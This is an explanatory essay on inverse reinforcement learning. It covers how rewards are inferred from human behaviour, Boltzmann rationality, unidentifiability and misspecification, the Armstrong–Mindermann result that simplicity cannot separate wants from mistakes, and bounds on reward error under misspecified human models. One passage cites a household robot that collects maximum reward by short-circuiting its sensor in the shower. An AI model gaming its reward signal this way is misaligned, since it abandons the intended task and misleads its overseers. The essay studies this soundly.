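# Wrong models of people in reward learning, and whether borrowing folk psychology helps

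## How wants are inferred from behaviour, and what must be assumed

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that works out what a person wants from what they do. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula that scores it. Cleaning a table and scrambling an egg are common examples. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

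We can infer what people want from their choices only if we assume something about how wants lead to choices. A driver who takes the longer road may like the scenery, or may have missed a turning. A *human model* (also called a planner or a behavioural model) is the assumed rule by which a person's wants and beliefs produce behaviour. Every method of reward learning needs one, and all the commonly used ones simplify how people behave.

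### Rewards, policies and the way back

Suppose an office worker stops at the canteen's dessert counter after lunch. The *state* is the worker's situation: at the counter, alert at a desk later, or sluggish at a desk later. The *actions* at the counter are taking cake and taking fruit. In general, an action leads to a new state only with some probability, but in this example cake always brings a sluggish afternoon and fruit always brings an alert one.

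A *reward function* describes what the worker wants by giving a number to each outcome or step. For example, eating cake might be worth 4, eating fruit 2, a sluggish afternoon −2 and an alert one 0. A *policy* is a rule that gives the worker's action in every situation, or the probability of each possible action.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A reward one step away is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.5, cake comes to 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3, against 2 for fruit. A more patient worker with γ = 0.9 gets only 2.2 from cake and barely prefers it. From here on, the *value* of an action means its immediate reward plus the discounted later ones.

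Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the policy that collects the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed actions in a sequence of decisions and looks for a reward function that would account for them. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as a way to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists had already been doing something very similar under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

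Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to copy a demonstrator can use a false reward function if it helps the copying, but someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about needs a true one.

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices from an explicit or implied set of options. A person who compares two robot movements chooses between those two, while a person who demonstrates a movement implicitly chooses from every movement they could have made. Someone who presses the off switch could have left the robot running, so the press is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues fit physical corrections,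 spoken instructions, praise and punishment into the same scheme, and even the state in which people leave a room, such as shoes lined up by the door. To connect the options to the reward, the scheme also needs a mapping from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. Both the set of options and the mapping are assumptions, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an implied set is risky because the designer may get it wrong.

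### The Boltzmann model

The simplest human model is that people always take the best option. It copes badly with a worker who takes cake on most days and fruit on the others, because a perfect chooser would mix only if the two were exactly tied. Most researchers therefore allow for some noise, and the commonest way to do so is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value:

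P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

To get actual probabilities, divide each term by the sum of the terms for all the options. With two options the formula boils down to a statement about the difference between them:

log [P(cake) / P(fruit)] = β × (value of cake − value of fruit)

The *rationality coefficient*, β, sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0, the worker is equally likely to choose either dessert. As β grows, the worker chooses the better dessert more often, with a probability that approaches 1. A negative β means the worker tends to choose the worse one.

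Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for a person who is content with a choice that is good enough on average. Among all the patterns of choice that meet that standard, the Boltzmann pattern is the most random, so it builds in the least extra structure. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses best, but for reasons that are partly hidden from the observer. If the hidden reasons follow a particular distribution, the choices look Boltzmann from outside. Rawat and Rust contrast this with early Bayesian work in IRL, which treated the randomness as error. When the worker takes fruit on a Tuesday, the economist and the Bayesian assign that choice the same probability, but the economist supposes an unrecorded reason, such as a heavy breakfast, while the Bayesian supposes a slip.

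A more basic objection to Boltzmann rationality is that it ignores how often people do not know what their options are worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every action exactly before choosing with some randomness.

Given a human model, the step back from behaviour to reward is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

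The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before any behaviour was observed. The human model supplies the middle term, which turns an action into evidence. Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely, that cake is worth 1 more than fruit to the worker or 1 less. With β = 1, seeing the worker choose cake once raises the probability that the worker prefers cake to 73%, and seeing it three times raises it to 95%. An observer who assumes β = 0.5 regards the worker as less reliable and reaches only 82% after the same three choices. With β = −1, the three choices lower the probability to 5%.

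### One record of choices, three answers

Suppose the record is long enough to establish that the worker takes cake 73% of the time and fruit 27%. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so β times the difference in value must be about 1. The difference itself depends on the β the observer assumes.

| Assumed β | Inferred value of cake minus fruit | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
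| 0.5 | 2 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

Each row is a *decomposition*, meaning a human model and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. Every row fits the same data perfectly.

Cake comes out ahead whether β is 1 or 0.5. More generally, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the inferred reward is the true one multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best, but it matters when the worker's pleasure is weighed against something measured separately. If providing cake costs the kitchen 1.5 on the same scale, cake is worth providing in the second row but not in the first. When data are scarce, the effect is more than a change of scale. In the small simulated worlds of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement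 Learning* (2026), learning from few demonstrations went best when the method assumed a less reliable expert than the true one.

The row with β = −1 reverses the worker's wants, so that the worker prefers fruit but mostly fails to take it. Almost nobody would believe this of an ordinary person at a dessert counter, and the usual definition of the Boltzmann model allows only positive β. That restriction is sensible, but it does not come from the record of desserts. It is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake, which observing behaviour cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations does not supply it either.

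### Too many answers, or a false assumption

Two different things can go wrong here, and a remedy for one of them can bring on the other.

*Unidentifiability* means that several reward functions fit all possible data equally well. Ng and Russell called it degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it and so no behaviour of a perfect chooser can rule it out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation of unidentifiability to Russell in 1998 and stress that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

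This problem arises even when the human model is exactly right. In the original canteen example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 both known, cake is worth 4 at once and the sluggish afternoon subtracts 2, which is discounted to 1, for a total of 3. The total would also be 3 if cake were worth only 3 at once and the worker didn't mind a sluggish afternoon. Both explanations predict that the worker chooses cake 73% of the time, so a longer record of the same lunches cannot show which is right.

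The two stories predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose the canteen starts serving a free coffee that prevents the sluggishness. In the original story, cake is now ahead by 2, and the worker should take it 88% of the time. In the rival story, the coffee changes nothing, so the share stays at 73%. Rawat and Rust state the general result that reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. This is a problem because predicting behaviour in new circumstances is a large part of the reason for inferring a reward function.

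*Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed human model and the way the person really behaves. Skalse and Abate formalise it as follows. Let g be the true rule that turns the person's reward function R* into behaviour, and let f be the rule that the researcher assumes. With unlimited data, the researcher ends up with some reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). If f and g are the same, the only remaining problem is that several R may satisfy the equation. If they differ, R may be far from R* even when it is the only solution, and more data of the same sort makes the researcher more confident without making R more accurate.

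The usual way to resolve unidentifiability is to add assumptions. Economists often pick one action in each state and treat its reward as known. This leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent facts in the observed policy, so the equations have one solution. In the canteen example, if we fix fruit at 2 and both kinds of afternoon at 0, cake must be worth 3. But if the original story is true, that answer is wrong. The worker likes cake more than that and does mind the sluggish afternoons, and anyone who relied on the result would see no point in offering the coffee. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because the model can fit behaviour perfectly while the rewards are false. Fixing β at 1 works the same way. It selects one row of the table, but the record of desserts doesn't show whether that row is right.

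More varied data is a better remedy where it is available. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the person's choices follow a particular noisy-choice model close to Boltzmann's. In the canteen, adding the days with coffee would be enough. But those days would not correct an observer who wrongly assumed that the worker leans towards better options, because a worker who prefers fruit, welcomes sluggish afternoons and always leans towards the worse option would also take cake 88% of the time on them.

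Nobody expects to eliminate misspecification. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Their paper *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) asks whether a roughly accurate model is enough, or whether small errors in it cause serious problems.

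### What people assume about each other

People face the same problem every day and seem to manage. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. An economist who assumed, as is standard in the field, that people's beliefs match the facts would have to conclude that Ben wants anchovies. A friend who knows that Ben hates them would conclude that he picked up the wrong can.

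The friend is using *folk psychology*, the everyday assumptions people use to explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and character. Inferring another's mental states is called *mentalizing*, or theory of mind. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), it requires at least three things: attributing attitudes such as belief and desire, attributing their contents (that this can holds tuna), and understanding how the attitudes relate to one another. Philosophers dispute whether this ability amounts to a theory, but psychologists have had some success modelling it as *inverse planning*, in which the observer assumes that an agent plans and reasons back from its actions to its beliefs and desires. Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* treats the two as the same computation.

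An AI system could perhaps borrow the assumptions that let human observers dismiss the upside-down worker so easily, but those assumptions model how people think others choose, and may be wrong about how people actually choose. Jara-Ettinger suggests that human theory of mind may work precisely because it only approximates how people decide. An approximation that works well enough between friends might work less well when a machine uses it to infer what somebody wants.

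How inaccurate is the inferred reward when the human model is wrong? And can folk psychology supply what behaviour alone cannot, or does it bring people's own systematic errors with it? One well-known candidate for such an error is *correspondence bias*, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character or attitudes when the situation explains it. If the office worker chose cake in a week when the canteen had run out of fruit, a system with this bias would infer a strong liking for cake.

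## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

Someone who watched the office worker for a lifetime would still have to decide which desserts the worker wanted and which were lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone leaves this question entirely open. They also argued, partly from a conjecture, that preferring simple explanations does not help.

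Armstrong and Mindermann write the human model, or planner, as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Foresight, habits and biases are all part of p. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π, and is therefore a decomposition of π, if p(R) = π. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy assigns exactly one action to each state. To set aside the problem of scarce data, they suppose that the observer already knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so the observer can predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further.

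Suppose the worker's days are either calm or stressed, and the choice of dessert doesn't affect which kind of day comes next. The worker's policy is fruit on every calm day and cake on every stressed one.

### Any reward fits any policy

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, take the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. The policy is therefore consistent with the worker loving cake, detesting it, or having no feelings about food. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function, so the policy also rules out very few planners.

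In Bayes' rule, P(π | R) is an average over planners, weighted by how plausible each planner is, and the weights cannot be learned from behaviour. The toy world has four possible policies, so if all planners are equally likely, each reward function leads to the observed policy with probability 1/4, and the observer's prior over reward functions does not change.

When the human model is known, the ambiguity is much narrower. Rawat and Rust write it out: without further restrictions on rewards, behaviour cannot distinguish a reward function r from

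r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

where h attaches any number you like to each state. The two stories about the sluggish afternoon are an example. Let h be −2 for the sluggish afternoon and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.5. The reward for cake falls from 4 to 3, the reward for the afternoon rises from −2 to 0, and the first story has become the second. Watching the same person in a suitably different environment can separate those two. It cannot do the same for an unknown planner, because for any reward function there is also a planner that fits whatever the person does in the new environment.

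### Half the worst possible loss

The *regret* of a policy, for a given reward function, is the reward the best policy would collect minus the reward this policy collects. Suppose a machine orders the worker's dessert for ten days, without information about whether the worker values fruit at 1 and cake at 0 or the other way round. If it orders fruit on k days, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is at least half the maximum possible regret of 10.

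In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the general version for a machine whose reward signal may be false in any way. Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. Without information about which signals are false, the robot cannot rule out that the shower really is good and that the signal for baking cakes is false.

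The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, in which high rewards become low and low ones high. Choose the reward function with the widest gap between the best attainable total, M, and the worst, m. A machine that cannot tell this function from its mirror image behaves the same way under both. If it collects G under the first, its regret there is M − G, and its regret under the mirror image is G − m. These sum to M − m, so the larger is at least half of the maximum. For any policy σ that the machine might follow:

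max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R))

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to an unknown planner, which distorts the evidence about wants much as a faulty sensor distorts a reward signal. One reviewer of an earlier version of their paper remarked, in the reviews published by the NIPS conference (2018), that this transfer took little work and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution. The bound also describes only the worst case, without giving the probability of doing that badly, and its proof fails if the observer has a good reason to exclude mirror images.

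### Three degenerate explanations

An observer who assumes nothing about planners unsurprisingly learns nothing about wants. Researchers in other fields usually get around similar theorems with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by constructing three planner-reward pairs that are simple but absurd.

The *indifferent planner* produces π whatever the reward is, and is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, the worker wants nothing and just acts. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the worker does and 0 for anything else, so the worker never makes a mistake. Reversing both parts gives an *anti-greedy planner*, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the worker does.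 On this account, the worker always does the available thing they hate most.

The table also lists a more ordinary explanation, that the worker always prefers fruit but gives in under stress, and the exact negative of that explanation.

| Explanation | Reward on calm days (fruit / cake) | Reward on stressed days (fruit / cake) | How the worker chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
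| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows π regardless | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Highest reward | Fruit when calm, cake when stressed |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Lowest reward | Cake when calm, fruit when stressed |
| Gives in under stress | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Highest when calm, lowest when stressed | Fruit every day |
| Negative of the row above | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Lowest when calm, highest when stressed | Cake every day |

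Every row reproduces the policy perfectly, but each would lead a helper to act differently. The greedy row looks reasonable in such a small world, since plenty of people do like cake more when they are stressed. Over a whole life, though, the greedy construction implies that the worker wanted to miss trains and misread labels every time they did so. The last row isn't obviously absurd, since it could describe someone who would enjoy cake every day but goes without it out of pointless habit until stress breaks the habit.

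### Why a preference for short descriptions does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of one digit have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to list them.

Take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it may be, and suppose that its program is a million bits long. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, and you have a program for π. From there, a few more instructions produce each of the degenerate pairs:

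- For the indifferent pair, the planner ignores its input and runs π, and the reward function returns 0.
- For the greedy pair, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't. The planner is a loop that looks for the highest number.
- The anti-greedy pair takes the greedy pair and adds two minus signs.

If the additions are never more than 200 bits, no degenerate pair is longer than 1,000,200 bits. All three are therefore close to the minimum, even though nobody knows what the shortest pair is.

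Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) is also compatible with the behaviour, but with exactly the opposite wants. Two changes of sign convert either pair into the other, so neither description can be much longer than the other. The last two rows of the table are an example, and their descriptions are practically the same length.

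These proofs depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount (roughly, the length of a translator), but that amount can be enormous. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair has a very long description, and the theorem would be false in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages. They call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the conversions just described, from any compatible pair to each degenerate pair and to its own negative, adds more than c to the length. They leave it to intuition how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. Still, the condition looks easy to meet, because ordinary languages need only a loop and a comparison to find the highest reward. A language in which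 the sensible pair was very short would already have somebody's judgement about wants and mistakes built into it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. We could penalise running time as well as length, but the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower because it runs π once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a fix in which the planner inspects the reward function's program, detects that it is π with a wrapper around it, and runs π only once. Another suggestion is to require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture can still meet the requirement, such as the indifferent pair on calm days and the greedy pair on stressed ones.

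Machine learning engineers rarely compute anything like Kolmogorov complexity. They use *regularisation*, which penalises complicated models during training. In a note introducing Armstrong's post giving an informal version of the theorem, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation in general, though Shah takes the proof as a hint that regularisation would fail too.

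### Is the sensible pair really longer?

The degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. To conclude that Occam's razor misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be more complex than these. They call a pair sensible if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Nobody can write those judgements down in full, so they offer the extra complexity as a conjecture and give reasons for it.

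One reason is that human errors take a lot of detail to describe. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the greedy worker never errs and the anti-greedy worker errs by the same amount at every step.

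Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as an error. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people differed over which choices in a famous puzzle about gambles were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Given this disagreement, picking out one sensible pair would take information that isn't in π. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour.

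These reasons do not establish the conclusion. Human behaviour is itself very complex, so the sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way of producing it. If so, the program for π inside each degenerate pair would be the sensible planner running on the sensible reward function. The wrapper around that program would make each degenerate pair slightly longer than the sensible one, and a search through programs in order of length would reach the sensible pair first. The fact that the sensible pair contains information that π lacks does not support the conclusion either, because every way of producing π singles out one way among many and so contains such information.

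The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and it is easy to construct a degenerate explanation with no initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The parallel isn't exact, because a physicist who only wants correct predictions can accept a strange division between laws and conditions, while an observer of the worker already has perfect predictions and is trying to divide wants from mistakes. But physicists also ask what would have happened if things had started differently, and to answer that they need a sound division too.

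Armstrong and Mindermann's best defence is that a sensible pair determines how far the person falls short in every state. Either the shortfalls can all be calculated simply from π, or the sensible pair must be much longer than π. The reviewer who objected to the regret theorem also complained that the constants in the proofs had no upper limits, and that the paper made a strong and unjustified assumption that the shortfalls stay complex once π is known. After Armstrong and Mindermann replied, the reviewer found their explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Nobody has found a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from π, which is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that there isn't one.

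How much this matters depends on how strongly the observer favours simpler hypotheses. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a rival 200 bits longer starts out 2^200 times less probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, it would easily beat the degenerate pairs. Its lead over its own negative would be far less secure, because two minus signs add only a few bits and an equally reasonable language might make the negative shorter. The proofs show that simplicity isn't guaranteed to pick the right wants, though it may still do so in some cases.

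### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a related conclusion without using a theorem about complexity. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, yet he considers it wide open.

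Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of the worker would only choose fruit on calm days and cake on stressed ones, as the worker does. A machine meant to choose better than the worker has to know which of those choices to drop, and only a model of the worker's mistakes can provide that.Engineers can't test the model of mistakes by its predictions, because every row of the table predicts the worker's choices equally well. For this reason Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

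He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

Christiano also doubts that a person is a rational agent plus some noise. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what a brain optimises may be reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they ask. He thinks cognitive science will quite likely show that the question is badly posed. This also weakens the hope that the sensible pair of planner and reward function is the shortest, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into those two parts.

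### What Alice's algorithm shows

The theorems concern observers who see only behaviour. An observer who could also see how the person arrives at an action would have more evidence. Armstrong's *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* illustrates the difference with a case he credits to Xavier O'Rourke.

Alice is in the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She can only call or fold, and Bob has no further move. Only one holding could beat her cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She may want the money, or she may want to take Bob home and think that letting him win will put him in a good mood.

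| | Alice expects to win the hand | Alice expects to lose the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. This rules out two combinations of belief and want, but she may still have either belief and either want.

Armstrong argues that asking Alice what she wants may not help, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker strategy and sexual interest. Watching her for longer may not help either, since an earlier run of aggressive play might show that she wants money or that she thinks Bob will enjoy beating a worthy opponent. In *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* he concedes that other evidence from her life would normally settle the matter, such as how she responds when Bob flirts or what she tells her closest friends. But an observer who draws conclusions from this evidence is already assuming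 a good deal about how people work. The theorem guarantees a possible Alice who wants Bob yet acts in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would, and we dismiss her because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer can read Alice's algorithm. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Both call in this hand, but Alice is plainly trying to win if she uses the first and to lose if she uses the second.

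The difference between wants and mistakes is plain in a program if the names in it mean what they appear to mean. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* considers a routine whose output depends on how confident Bob looks. The output might measure the strength of Bob's hand, but if Alice thinks Bob is a good bluffer, the same number could mean that she expects his hand to be weak. Armstrong suggests looking at how the routine learns. If it corrects itself in the right direction whenever Bob's cards are revealed, it is reasonable to read its output as an estimate of his hand. A human brain has no labelled variables, so an observer would have to interpret everything in it this way.

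Even fully understanding an agent's algorithm may not be enough to tell what it wants. In the post that Shah introduced, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to start by pressing the first of two buttons, change to the other button whenever an outsider presses a switch, and shut off after a large number of turns. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the outsider overrides its wishes by pressing the switch once. Or it may want to press the second, in which case the same press lets it do so. Or each press may change what it wants. Unlike Alice's program, this one contains no step that compares outcomes, so no part of it can be read as a want.

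### How much the observer has to assume

A normative assumption, in Armstrong's formal sense, is anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. It could be a prior over pairs, or the assumption that people are fully rational. Inferring Alice's wants from her program also relies on the normative assumption that she cares about the quantities she computes and acts on.

A simple assumption can be enough to find a sensible reward function, even if that function is immensely complex. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a procedure that scans an agent's code for two components, one that turns a history of events into a number and another that uses the first to choose actions. If it finds both and can confirm that the agent acts by running the second on the first, it returns the first as the reward function. Otherwise it returns zero. This short procedure can extract a reward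 function far longer than itself. The procedure can't work for every program, because no general method can verify what arbitrary code does, and it would return zero for a human brain. Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate procedure that works on people and may fail on everything else.

In the discussion under Armstrong's post about the buttons, Armstrong and a commenter disagreed about whether a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate wants from mistakes. The commenter described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich with it, and argued that we can reject any reward function on which the commenter would rather have been stabbed. Armstrong agreed that rejecting a particular reward function is easy, but answered that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. He said that excluding them all would amount to writing out the sensible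 one by hand. The commenter replied that each test removes a whole class of bad reward functions at once, and the two did not settle how many tests would be needed.

How much an observer can infer also depends on how strong an assumption they make about the person's behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can in general recover only the preferred action in each state, not how the other actions rank. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, they can bound the error of the whole inferred reward function, with bounds that depend on how often the person visited each state. Those bounds hold only if the person is Boltzmann-rational.

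Armstrong calls the inference of human wants "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people often agree about each other's wants and so must share some normative assumptions. He proposes to extract those assumptions and give them to the machine. A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* objected that people's ways of judging each other are just as unidentifiable as their wants. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the wants, but did not think either task was insoluble, because an observer can look inside the brain as well as at behaviour. The critic doubted that neuroscience would make this possible within ten years, but was still more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning human values.

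## How far a small error in the human model can distort the reward

Engineers normally choose a human model in advance, which removes much of the ambiguity of an unknown one, but the model they choose will still be somewhat wrong. If small errors in the model always led to small errors in the inferred reward function, engineers could improve the model gradually and expect the reward function to improve too. But if a small error could make the reward function wildly wrong, a better model would not guarantee a more accurate reward function unless the model was perfect.

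Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that under conditions they consider mild, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. These mathematical results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which rewards a person might have and what makes two rewards similar.

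*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a false model of the person from statistical misspecification, in which the learner's functions are too simple to represent the person's policy or values. A more flexible neural network can fix statistical misspecification, but not a false model of the person.

### One observed action and a tiny quirk

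Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by its parameters θ, a list of numbers. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed human model. Hong and colleagues measure how wrong the model is with the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the true and assumed policies agree.

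The pessimistic result is easiest to see in a slightly adapted version of the paper's own example. A person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reward for setting a is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is correct except that when θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from an interval around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. Even then, the person lands in that interval only about 6 times in 10,000. The KL divergence is about 0.01, so by this measure the model is very good.

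Now suppose the learner sees one action, and it falls in the interval. Under the Boltzmann model, a θ close to 1 best explains a setting near 0.99. But only somebody with a θ close to 0 has the quirk, so the correct model would put θ at the other end of the range, and the Boltzmann model's inferred reward is about as wrong as it could be.

The general theorem covers every decision problem with continuous actions, every assumed model and every finite dataset. For any ε > 0, there is a human policy that stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model, in every state and for every reward function, but makes the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. The theorem also requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one, so the error can't be blamed on an unlucky sample.

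That requirement is weaker than it appears. With a continuous dial, the "most likely" action is the one with the highest probability density, and in the example the person chooses from the interval around it 6 times in 10,000. The proof also constructs the person after the data are collected, placing the quirk exactly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, and this seems right. A few more observed actions from the same person would almost certainly fall outside that interval.

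### When the reward error stays in proportion

For people without such quirks, Hong and colleagues prove a bound:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π*(·|s; θ*) ‖ π̃(·|s; θ*))]

Here θ* is the true parameter and θ̃ is the inferred one, while π* is the person's policy and π̃ is the assumed one. The average on the left is over datasets, and the average on the right is over the states s that the person visits. The model may therefore be badly wrong about situations the person rarely encounters.

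The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Take any state and action and plot the logarithm of the action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c:

log π(a|s; θ′) ≤ log π(a|s; θ) + ∇log π(a|s; θ)·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

With plenty of data, the bound follows from the curve of the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions, again plotted against θ. The learner picks the peak, θ̃. Because the curve bends, its height at θ* is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² below the peak. This gap can't exceed the KL divergence, because even a perfect model of the person would give their actions an average log-probability only that much higher than the assumed model does at θ*. Combining the two inequalities and rearranging gives the bound.

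The bound depends heavily on c. If the divergence is 0.01, θ is off by at most 0.14 when c is 1, but may be off by as much as 4.5 when c is 0.001. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the maximum error in θ requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues explain that log-concavity means an action that has started to lose its appeal as a reward parameter θ increases can't regain it. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. They found that this condition can fail even on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A person who moves up might have a low θ or a high one, so the likelihood of θ has two peaks, and a small change in the human model could move the learner's estimate from one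 to the other.

They also work out how large the divergence can get for two familiar human failings. If the person discounts the future with γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. If the person instead has false beliefs about where actions lead, the bound is 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)², where Δ is the largest total error in the believed probabilities for any one action.

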